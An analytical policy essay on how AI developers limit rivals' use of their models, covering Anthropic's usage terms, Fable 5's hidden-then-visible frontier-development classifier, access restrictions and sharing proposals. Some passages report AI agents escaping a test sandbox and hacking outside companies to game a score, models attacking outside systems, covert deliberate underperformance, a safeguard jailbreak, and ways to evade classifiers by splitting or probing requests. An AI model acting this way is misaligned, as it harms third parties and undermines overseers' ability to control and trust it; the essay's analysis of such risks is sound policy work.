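In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on sales in China to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. The rule covers any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in a country where Anthropic doesn't sell. Before that, a Chinese company could have bought access through a subsidiary in Singapore, for example. Anthropic argued that such companies may have to share data with their government and could use Claude to advance their own AI development. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial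 Times* that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

This rule addresses spillover more directly than a ban on competing use does, because Anthropic can check who owns a company before the company sends any requests. But the rule works only on companies that give their real names, and the distillation campaigns of 2026 used tens of thousands of fake accounts.

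### Would the clauses hold up in court?

Developers have mostly enforced these clauses by closing accounts. A lawsuit would be harder, partly because copyright law gives them little support. In the United States, copyright protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. Two months earlier, the US Copyright Office had concluded that writing prompts doesn't by itself make someone the author of the result. Developers' terms also usually give the customer whatever rights exist in the output. So if a rival trains on Claude's answers, Anthropic probably has no copyright in them.

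Anthropic would have to rely on the contract, but US courts disagree about whether a contract can restrict copying of material that copyright doesn't protect. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a licence that limited what buyers could do with a database of telephone listings, although nobody could own the listings. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims by X, formerly Twitter, against the data-collection company Bright Data, partly because X was using its terms to control the copying of posts it didn't own. A ban on copying a model's outputs is open to the same objection, but a ban on using the service to write a competitor's training software is probably safer because it has less to do with copying.

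Even a valid contract binds only those who agree to it. A company that buys saved conversations from a data vendor never accepted Anthropic's terms, and neither did someone who finds Claude's answers on a public website. If the rival did accept them, Anthropic would need to show what it lost. The rival paid for its tokens, and nobody has measured how much sooner its next model arrived. A court in California could still award damages against a Chinese company, but collecting them might require a Chinese court to recognise the judgment. (Arbitration awards are generally easier to enforce abroad, since China and the United States have both joined the main treaty on them.)

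A developer has a firmer case against a buyer who lies about who they are. A buyer who uses false names and stolen cards may be committing fraud, whatever the law says about outputs. A rival's engineer who uses an honest account for a forbidden purpose hasn't lied about their identity. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is entitled to use a computer system doesn't break the main federal hacking law merely by using it for an improper reason.

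Competition law could also limit the clauses. An American company can generally refuse to deal with a rival, and European law makes exceptions mainly for companies that dominate a market. But forbidding a customer to compete goes further than refusing to sell. California law voids many agreements that stop people from engaging in a lawful business, though the state's Supreme Court decided in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) that courts should judge restraints between businesses by their effect on competition. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a software licence barred customers from developing competing programs for 99 years. A US appeals court found that this was a misuse of copyright and refused to enforce the copyright, even against people who had copied the program.

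Anthropic's clause would probably survive an antitrust challenge, because it lasts only as long as a customer uses Claude and customers can buy strong models elsewhere. The legal risk would grow if the leading developers agreed not to sell research help to a careless rival. Their agreement would keep the rival from switching to another supplier, as it could if one developer refused alone, but US courts are much more suspicious of joint refusals to deal. Safety might not be an adequate defence, either. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's claim that it had to ban competitive bidding because cheap engineering would endanger the public.

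### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

With Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, Anthropic tried to enforce its terms inside the product. It limited requests for frontier model development, such as building pretraining pipelines (the software that runs the first and largest stage of training), building distributed training infrastructure (which spreads training over many chips) or designing AI chips. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It announced them in one paragraph of a 319-page system card. Anthropic has since replaced the wording, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original.

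Unlike Fable 5's safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, these did not tell users when they had triggered. Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic said it could weaken the answers by modifying the user's prompt, by applying a steering vector (a pattern added to the model's internal activity that pushes its behaviour in a particular direction), or by using parameter-efficient fine-tuning (which changes how a model behaves by training a small number of parameters).

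The reaction was fast and mostly hostile. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected responses from researchers and policy experts. The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert was appalled to lose access to a leading model for research "in an under the table fashion". Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that someone applying AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of the work. Anthropic's list of targets suggests that the limits would not affect most such projects, but because the limits were hidden, a cancer researcher could not check whether they applied.

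Within about a day, Anthropic told reporters "We made the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and promised to make the limits visible that week. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for hiding them. Users can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said that hiding the safeguards let it target them more narrowly and release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives.

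In section 1.5 of its *System Card* (2026), as revised on June 11, Anthropic says it is concerned about "accelerating the overall pace of AI development" but remains uncertain how severe the risks are. It explains that the classifiers enforce its existing ban on building competing models, and so avoid speeding up "the actors most willing to violate these terms". In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request now goes to the latest Opus model (Opus 4.8 at the time), and the user sees a notice. On the API, the request fails with a stated reason unless the customer has arranged for another model to take over.

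Anthropic gave Fortune a further reason, reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that makes those chips run well, and Anthropic didn't want Claude to erode that lead by optimising an adversary's chips. The classifier suits this narrower aim better than it suits slowing AI development in general.

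### Which Claude models have the safeguard now?

On June 9, Anthropic announced a policy of secretly weakening Claude's answers to AI developers. By June 11 it had dropped the secrecy but kept the restriction, so articles that say Claude secretly weakens these answers are out of date. Fable 5 soon went offline temporarily because of a US government order, and the visible safeguard was still in place when it returned.

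Fable 5.1, released on September 1, has it too. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5 or Fable 5.1* lists distributed training infrastructure, chip design and "kernel development for certain non-standard chips" among the tasks that either model may pass to an Opus model. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying matrices, as fast as the chip allows. Kernels weren't among the examples in June, and their inclusion now fits the concern about adversaries' chips.

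Anthropic has also extended the classifier beyond the Fable line. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5 or Opus 5.5*, Opus 5.5 passes a small set of such requests to Opus 5, which has no classifier of this kind.

It is less clear whether Fable 5.2, released on November 9, still has the safeguard. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and the product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, names the same two areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes Fable as differing from the restricted Mythos model mainly in those areas. The omission is weak evidence that the safeguard was removed, because the introduction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 also names only biology and cybersecurity, even though the help page shows that Fable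 5.1 has the frontier-development classifier.

The API documentation also leaves unclear whether Fable 5.2 has the same restriction as Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the models with safety classifiers but omits Fable 5.2, which certainly has some, probably because Anthropic hadn't updated the list. It seems unlikely that Anthropic would add a restriction to Opus 5.5 and then drop it from a stronger model two months later.

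Anthropic openly promotes Fable 5.2 for machine learning research loops, in which the model changes something, measures the result and tries again. It also advertises the model's skill at ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much that part contributed. Frontier developers spend a lot of time on this kind of work. So even if Fable 5.2 has the classifier, Anthropic seems to aim it at training infrastructure and hardware, while selling help with much of the experimental work.

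### Safety or commercial advantage?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the hidden limits greatly strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Anthropic's own documents give that argument some support. The system card presents the safeguard as a response to the risks of faster AI development, but a later section heading calls it one of the company's "competitive use safeguards". The API documentation defines the blocked category as help with developing competing models, without mentioning danger.

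Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group fast.ai, objected more specifically that Anthropic was allowing itself to use the best model for frontier research while denying others the same help. He argued that the frontier would therefore keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes his alternative, in which the leading laboratory agrees not to use its best model for frontier work but lets everyone else do so.

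Howard is right that the classifier does little to slow the overall pace, because it doesn't restrict Anthropic's own research, which sets much of that pace. METR put the company's progress in October at about twice its earlier rate. If Anthropic's main worry were overall speed, the obvious first step would be to limit its internal use of its models.

Contrary to Howard's claim, his alternative wouldn't stop the frontier from advancing. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and works without AI help, while a follower uses the leader's model and goes 1.6 times as fast. The frontier moves at the leader's unaided pace for ten months, until the follower catches up. The follower then becomes the leading laboratory and has to stop using its own best model, but it can keep using the other company's nearly equal one. The plan slows progress at first, but the original leader loses its whole lead.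 Someone who thinks all laboratories are about equally careful might accept that, but for anyone who thinks the leader is unusually careful, the plan gives up the main benefit of having such a leader.

The case for the classifier therefore rests on Anthropic's second reason, that other developers might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. If that is true, the purpose of the classifier is to slow those developers and not Anthropic. But a company that cared only about market share would also want to slow its rivals, so the advantage the classifier gives Anthropic isn't evidence for one motive over the other.

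Mowshowitz, who defended the restriction but not the secrecy, thinks both motives play a part and are legitimate. He says a company may reasonably object to customers using its product to build a replacement. He also argues that without a restricted Fable 5, customers would realistically have used Opus 4.8 for everything, since Anthropic was never going to sell the unrestricted Mythos 5 to the public. By that comparison, even an AI developer whose requests often fail is no worse off than before. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback.

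Andrew Ng, who once led the Google Brain research team, rejects the restriction even when it is visible. He points out that the whole field, including Anthropic, has benefited from open research, especially Google researchers' paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He compares the restriction to Microsoft forbidding customers to write competing software with its tools, and doubts that other people's advances in AI are unsafe while Anthropic's own are not.

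The comparison with Microsoft is a good argument against a purely commercial restriction, but a weaker one against a safety restriction, because a rival word processor doesn't endanger people who never chose to use it. Ng's point about open research is also about fairness, and doesn't show that the next advance is safe to share. But he is right that Anthropic has asked others to accept its judgement of who is dangerous, and it has a large financial interest in that judgement.

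Anthropic could do more to show that safety is the main motive. It already has verification programmes that give approved customers wider access for cybersecurity and for life sciences research. A similar programme for alignment researchers, or for developers whose safeguards had passed an outside audit, would let through the people a safety restriction has no reason to stop. It would also give rivals a reason to improve their safeguards. A company protecting its market share would have no reason to offer such a programme to a competitor. (Trade secrets are another possible motive. A model trained partly on Anthropic's internal documents might reveal the company's methods to anyone who asked it to build a training pipeline.)

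### Can a classifier tell who is building a frontier model?

A classifier can check what a user asks and what the model reads, but not what the user will do with the answer. This is a serious problem because safety and capabilities researchers use much of the same software. Someone who wants to give an open-weight model a hidden flaw, to test whether an audit finds it, needs a working training pipeline. Training interpretability tools on a very large model takes many chips, so it requires distributed training code. Either researcher could trigger the classifier while doing safety work.

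Small companies have a similar complaint. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) describes training a custom reranker, a model that improves the order of search results, for a travel app. Ready also fine-tunes CLIP, a model that connects images with text and was a frontier research project five years earlier. Because techniques move from frontier laboratories into ordinary products, a fixed list of forbidden techniques would restrict more and more people who have no interest in building a rival to Claude. Anthropic would have to keep revising the list, and customers would have to keep track of the changes.

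The original estimates, 0.03% of traffic and 0.1% of organisations, suggest that the hidden limits were narrow overall but heavy for the organisations they affected. If an affected organisation used Claude about as much as the average customer, roughly 30% of its requests would have got worse answers. At ten times the average use, the share would have been about 3%. Anthropic had reported more than 300,000 business customers in September 2025, so 0.1% would be about 300 companies. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so the limits may have affected many others.

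Frontier work is so rare that false positives are hard to avoid. Suppose 0.03% of requests are frontier development and a visible classifier flags 0.3% to leave a margin of safety. At least nine in ten flagged requests would come from people doing something else. Mowshowitz thinks this would still be less disruptive than the hidden version, because those users would know what had happened and would still get an answer from Opus. With the hidden version, many more people might suspect sabotage whenever Claude gave a poor answer about machine learning.

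Anthropic warned in June that false positives might increase while it refined the classifiers. By September it said this category's false positive rate was among its lowest, but it did not publish the figures. It still warns that harmless machine learning work can trigger a refusal. Willison would prefer that Anthropic remove the whole category.

### What happens when a rival splits up the work?

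A rival can try to avoid the classifier by splitting a forbidden project into harmless requests. For example, a distributed training system includes code for loading data, saving progress and sending numbers between machines. Ordinary companies need all of these. An engineer could ask for each piece separately and then combine them.

Anthropic's classifiers make it harder for a rival's engineer to hide a project's purpose. They check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier work, so an agent working in the rival's codebase would probably come across signs of that purpose. To hide those signs, the engineer would have to keep the agent away from most of the code, then explain each task, move the results by hand and fix whatever didn't fit. The engineer would lose much of the advantage of using an agent that can find its own way around a project.

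So a classifier can make a strong agent less useful to a rival even if it never stops a carefully disguised question. The same broad checking can also interrupt honest users, because Anthropic acknowledges that content a user didn't type can trigger a block. A safety researcher might lose access to Fable mid-task because the agent opened a file about training on many chips.

### How much does the weaker model still help?

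A rival can still get help when a request is blocked. At the launch, Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Fortune that Fable 5 scored 10 to 20 points higher than Opus 4.8. That is a big improvement, but Opus 4.8 had itself been a frontier model shortly before.

The bottleneck formula from earlier gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose Fable makes half of a rival's research four times as fast, which speeds up the whole by a factor of 1.6. Suppose also that the weaker Opus model makes the same half three times as fast (a guess). The table shows the rival's overall speed-up when the classifier catches different shares of that half.

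| Share of Fable's work that the classifier catches | Speed-up if Opus takes over | Speed-up with no AI help for that share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| One fifth | 1.58 | 1.43 |
| Half | 1.55 | 1.23 |
| All | 1.50 | 1.00 |

In the running example, when a rival goes 1.6 times as fast, the careful developer has time for 30 months' worth of safety work. If a classifier catches half of the rival's AI-assisted work and routes it to Opus, that rises to 31 months. It would be 33 months if Opus only doubled the speed of the work. Removing all AI help from that half would raise it to 39 months, but no single supplier can do that.

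The rival can also choose Opus 5 from the start. Anthropic says Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.8 across the board, and its frontier-development classifier applies only to Opus 5.5. So in practice the restriction delays a rival's access to Opus 5.5's help with a few kinds of work until Anthropic considers a comparable model safe to sell without the classifier. The rival can also use other companies' models. In Anthropic's published results, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a test of agentic coding, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5%. If Anthropic blocks a rival's task, the rival could use GPT-6 Astra instead and lose little, unless OpenAI blocked it too.

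Work on chips may be an exception. Models are especially good at making code faster, and faster kernels get more computing out of each chip. If better kernels gave a Chinese laboratory 50% more useful computing from its domestic chips, Greenblatt's rule implies that its research would go about 1.2 times as fast. A few requests could therefore have a disproportionate effect. Fewer innocent customers need this kind of help, since most companies run their models on standard chips with software that someone else has already optimised. Blocking kernel work for unusual chips is probably the most defensible part of the safeguard.

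### Hidden or visible limits?

Anthropic was right that a visible block is easier to get around than a hidden one. The API returns a refusal with the category "frontier_llm", so a rival can change its request one detail at a time until the refusals stop. Anthropic charges for these refused requests, but at Fable 5's price a thousand of them, at 5,000 tokens each, cost about $50, which is too little to deter a company that trains frontier models. Closing accounts that trigger repeated refusals should be a stronger deterrent.

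A hidden limit makes testing harder but not impossible. A rival could give Fable 100 coding problems with nothing to suggest frontier work, then give it the same problems inside what looks like a frontier laboratory's codebase. If the success rate fell from 60% to 40%, about 95 problems in each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A well-equipped laboratory could run this test in an afternoon. Ready has only one small app and one problem to solve, so it could not run the test or tell whether a bad answer came from the policy, the prompt or the problem itself.

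Hidden limits therefore do the most harm to people who can't test for them. They also weaken one of Anthropic's other safety arguments. In the same system card, the company assesses the risk that Claude might secretly undermine research at other AI developers. A customer can't easily tell whether a model is secretly sabotaging their work or its developer has secretly told it to do worse. If developers make hidden underperformance normal, customers will find it harder to notice and report sabotage.

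## Does limiting who gets the strongest models contain the effect?

A developer that can't reliably block a rival's requests can instead keep its strongest model away from most buyers. During 2026, Anthropic gave one model only to vetted partners, suspended two others after a US government order, and kept another for its own staff. Neither Anthropic nor the government gave research spillover as the main reason, and the two temporary restrictions probably delayed rivals by only days. Always keeping the best model inside the company would delay rivals more, but it wouldn't slow the company itself.

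### How to measure the delay

Restricting access to a strong model delays rivals only by the time they lose using a worse model while they catch up. The total time they take to reach the same ability overstates this delay, because they do most of that work themselves and would have done it anyway.

Suppose a rival has to wait *L* months for a model that would make its research *r*₁ times as fast, and manages a speed-up of *r*₀ until then. By the end of the wait, it is *L*(*r*₁ − *r*₀) months of unaided research behind where it would have been. It then works at *r*₁, so the restriction has delayed it by

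delay = *L*(1 − *r*₀/*r*₁).

If the rival would get a speed-up of 1.6 from the restricted model but can get 1.4 elsewhere, the restriction sets it back by an eighth of the waiting time. If it can get only 1.3 elsewhere, the setback is a little under a fifth of that time.

### Vetted partners: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to release it generally. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia could use it for defensive security work (Fortune, 2026). About 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries and said the existing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

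Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

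The best estimate of Anthropic's lead comes from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one score. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same spring, was about three months ahead. This suggests that Anthropic led by roughly four months, mostly in writing exploits. Some early comparisons found the two models equal, partly because they used an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several tests.

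OpenAI may have closed this gap by August, when it slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic had predicted in June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's progress is consistent with a four-month lead, but it provides little evidence about Project Glasswing, because OpenAI was building on its own models.

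Anthropic's lead was much smaller in general ability, which is more relevant to AI research than hacking is. When Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of its next model, it scored 161 on Epoch AI's general index and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 160, ProPakistani reported. So OpenAI had little to gain from buying access to Claude, though a developer with weaker models could have gained more.

Fable 5 went on sale on June 9, nine weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview. By the figures above, those nine weeks delayed a rival by 8 to 12 days. If the careful developer's alignment throughput had doubled, it could do two to three and a half weeks of unaided safety work in those 8 to 12 days. This gain is real but much smaller than the months of difference in the earlier examples. The estimate is also generous, because it assumes the rival would have used Mythos Preview fully from the first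 day.

The vetting was also poorly suited to stopping spillover, because Google, one of the first partners, is a frontier developer. Anthropic gave Google access for defensive security, and Google may have used it only for that. But an engineer who can use a model to repair a company's software could also use it to improve that company's training code. Vetted access for cyber defence tends to reach more users over time, since almost everyone has software to defend. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people will eventually need the most advanced cyber tools.

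### A government order: Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all its customers.

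The government acted after Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and prompted the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws in the company's tests, and that every model tested could produce the exploit, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. If Anthropic is right, the order did almost nothing to contain the ability that prompted it, because that ability was already widely available.

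Access returned in stages. On June 26, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. By the same calculation, that delayed a rival by two to four days. The actual delay was probably shorter, because Fable 5 already had limits on frontier development work. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale, so a rival could go back to Opus 4.8.

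The order was also a poor way to stop careless developers because it restricted access by nationality. An American engineer at a rival company could have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, but a Canadian researcher at Anthropic could not. Unlike the other restrictions, though, the order covered some of Anthropic's own researchers, so it could have slowed Anthropic as well as its customers.

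The suspension hurt people who defend computer systems. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift it, writing that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned that a broad ban on foreigners could split security teams, slow repairs and encourage less visible workarounds. Security teams had been using Mythos to prepare before attackers had anything similar, and the order left them less time to do so.

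Anthropic accepted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It argued that no frontier developer could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were grounds for a recall. Bove (2026) calls the outcome "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

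The settlement may affect spillover more than the suspension did. Anthropic promised designated government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so the partners can test them before broad release. If testing takes an extra month, rivals will get each future model a month later.

### Internal deployment only: Model 2

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, a model more capable than Mythos 5 that it had no plans to release. Staff used Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic called it a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)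 quotes the company as saying that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. So Anthropic may not have held Model 2 back for safety reasons.

Outsiders can't run Model 2 on the tests they use for other models, so it is hard to say how long a rival took to match it. A few months is a reasonable guess. OpenAI hadn't yet released GPT-6 Astra in August, but it later came within about four points of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's November model, on a test of agentic coding. OpenAI would probably have made that progress whether or not Anthropic sold Model 2.

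A developer contains spillover better by always keeping its newest model to itself than by delaying a single release. On rough figures for early 2026, a rival whose models are one quarter older than Anthropic's gets a speed-up of 1.6, and one whose models are two quarters older gets 1.3. Suppose safety research goes 1.8 times as fast and the rival would take 24 months without AI help. Increasing the rival's lag from one quarter to two then raises the safety work done before it arrives from 27 months' worth to 33. If the rival can get a speed-up of 1.4 from another supplier's models, the figure is 31.

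Keeping a model internal slows the spread of its abilities but does not stop it. When Anthropic uses Model 2, an internal model, to generate training data, later Claude models learn some of its abilities from that data, and Anthropic sells those models.

By November, some Anthropic and OpenAI employees wanted to go further and keep future frontier models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They described internal models that were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

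As a middle course, a company could keep a model internal and sell products made with it, for example in science or mathematics. This would contain spillover much better than an API does, because a rival could buy a new battery design but couldn't use the model behind it to fix a training run.

### Why withholding doesn't slow the developer

The staff's main worry was that they couldn't control the models, and not releasing a model doesn't solve that. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI had already revealed in July that agents running on its unreleased models escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test.

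Limiting access to the strongest model also does not slow down the developer that built it. In the earlier example with a careful leader, AI help cuts the time the leader needs from 24 months to 13.3. If the leader refuses to sell its best model, the rival arrives later, but the leader still arrives in 13.3 months, so legislatures and regulators have 10.7 fewer months to prepare.

Withholding a model could speed its developer up at first, because chips that would have served customers can run experiments instead. Under Greenblatt's rule, 20% more computing power makes research about 9% faster. An analyst quoted by Axios in August thought that if other companies slowed down and Anthropic didn't pause internally, Anthropic would most likely be the first to build AI as capable as people.

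The case for withholding depends on what the developer does with the longer lead. If it stops shortly before building a dangerous system and works on safety, every month of lead is useful. If it keeps going, a longer lead mainly determines who builds that system. Anthropic says it may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company, and that it delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security. This is some evidence of restraint, but delaying training for security is a much smaller step than stopping while ahead.

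### What withholding costs

Limiting access most obviously costs a developer revenue, which it needs to pay for computing power and safety research. One commenter on the forum post *Model access for third parties* doubted that AI companies could keep growing without releasing better models. Another suggested that they could keep the largest model to themselves and sell smaller ones trained with its help. That might satisfy customers, but it would also give rivals much of the research help that the developer was trying to withhold, because a well-trained smaller model can come close to the one that helped train it.

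The gap between what insiders and outsiders can use may also grow quickly. The post's author expects public models to trail the best internal ones by three to six months, and illustrates the possible effect with the numbers in the table, which come from a forecasting model and show how much the newest AI model and older ones speed up software research.

| Date in the forecast | Newest model | Model three months older | Model six months older |
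|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.5 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

The later figures are very speculative, and the bottleneck formula is a good reason to doubt them, but they illustrate how the same delay can matter more in some years than in others. A rival that has to use models three months older than the newest loses about ten days out of every three months at mid-2026 speeds, and about 2.7 months out of three with the February 2029 figures. At that point, withholding models would contain spillover well, but it would also leave almost everyone outside one company far behind.

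IFP lists a widening gap between internal and public models as a separate risk, because it could give one company great economic power or a large advantage in hacking and persuasion. IFP calls these risks speculative but thinks policymakers should take them seriously.

Outsiders also have a harder time checking models they can't use. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Independent testers could have helped with new tests. Members of the US Congress have also had trouble getting answers about internal testing. After Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models attacked outside systems, the office of Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained in a follow-up letter that the company hadn't fully explained which models and what period its review of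 141,006 test runs covered.

Limiting access also deprives safety researchers of a useful tool, and a model's safeguards can do the same even when it is on sale. In the discussion under the forum post, a researcher who works on controlling untrustworthy AI said cybersecurity safeguards had become a huge obstacle, even on Opus 4.8. Someone from the evaluation group Apollo said Apollo had no access to Fable without the strict limits on AI research. A METR employee thought always working under Fable's safeguards would seriously weaken METR's ability to measure how well AI does research. OpenAI, by contrast, gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol to test before release without the usual safeguards.

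Theft could undo most of the benefit. In the running example, a rival that buys each model a quarter late arrives in 15 months, while one that immediately steals the newest model, and has the chips to run it, gets a speed-up of 1.8 and arrives in 13.3 months. It also gets the model without classifiers or account checks. This is a reason to spend heavily on security before relying on secrecy, but not a reason to sell the model, because a thief can also steal the weights of a model that is on sale. IFP wants the US government to help develop and test security standards for model weights.

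### Should rivals get internal models too?

Some people in AI safety propose that once a developer starts using a model internally, it should have to let researchers at other frontier laboratories use it too, which is nearly the opposite of withholding.

The proposal aims to make the race less rewarding. Suppose one laboratory has the best coding model and another has the best data for training AI scientists. Today, the first can keep its coding model to itself and use it to catch up in science. Under the proposal, the second could combine that coding model with its better data. A laboratory that spent heavily on automating research would help its competitors as much as itself, so each would have less reason to do it and more reason to wait for another to do it. Progress might then slow without a regulator having to decide which models are dangerous.

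The proposal would also make it harder for one company to control the most powerful AI, and safety teams at competing companies could look for faults that the developer had missed. Those teams might have noticed something in the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face.

But in the short run, sharing speeds up everyone who is behind. In the example with a careful leader, the leader stays 5.4 months ahead if it sells its models as usual after a quarter's delay, but only 3.3 months ahead if both developers use the newest model from the start. The change in incentives would have to slow the leader considerably to make up for that, and laboratories would still have a strong commercial reason to build better coding agents, because customers pay a lot for them.

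Regulators would also have to check that a company hadn't given its competitors a weaker version or charged them an absurd price. The law would have to define who counts as a laboratory, and if it covered only American developers, Chinese ones would be free to keep their models secret. Sharing, like Jeremy Howard's proposal in the debate over Fable 5, gives up a careful leader's advantage, so it appeals mainly to people who worry more about one company gaining too much power.

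### Access for outside safety researchers

Giving internal models to independent safety researchers has a much better balance of benefits and risks. *Model access for third parties* proposes that evaluators, academics, small research groups and people working on defences have the same models as company staff. The post deliberately leaves out competing laboratories, partly because they raise difficult problems and already have models of their own.

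Suppose outsiders do half of all safety work, and that the newest model makes company staff 1.8 times as fast while older models make outsiders 1.3 times as fast. Giving outsiders the newest model would then raise total safety output by about 16%, without making a rival arrive any sooner. The author thinks access could eventually be worth more than a tenfold increase in outside staff. The size of that estimate depends on the steep speed-ups in the forecast, but its direction seems right. In the same discussion, another commenter expects most good safety work to happen outside the leading company when it matters most, because even among safety staff at frontier companies, most work for one that isn't in the lead.

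A developer can let outsiders test a model without letting them use it for their own work. METR could examine GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards, but may not have been allowed to use the model to write METR's software or plan its next study. Researchers who study a model may also need to retrain it or look at its internal activity, which exposes more of the developer's secrets.

Some help would probably still reach competitors. A researcher might share an account, move to a rival or publish a finding that also improves capabilities. But a few thousand vetted people are easier to monitor than millions of customers, and the developer could limit how much each of them uses. The larger obstacle may be government approval, which a participant in the discussion said outsiders might now need to use an unreleased frontier model.

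### Could the leader give up using its own model?

Howard's suggestion goes further than sharing, because the leading laboratory would let others use its best model but keep it out of its own frontier work. The June 10 thread quoted in Willison (2026) shows that Howard doesn't want AI development to slow down and would rather open it up to as many people as possible. The suggestion was a challenge to companies that say they want a slowdown while using their best models to go faster.

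Howard's proposal is fair as a challenge, but applying it as a rule would require knowing who is in front. Anthropic had released Fable 5 the day before Howard wrote, and it led Epoch AI's index by one point. A different set of benchmarks could have put OpenAI first, and the rule would then have stopped OpenAI from using its own model. A laboratory could also avoid first place by keeping its best model off the tests, which would make progress less visible.

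### What rules for every developer would change

A single company that stops using its best model loses ground, but it loses much less if its competitors have to stop too. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter, made this argument when it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter sought the ability to slow down later and didn't set a limit on the pace of development. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording.

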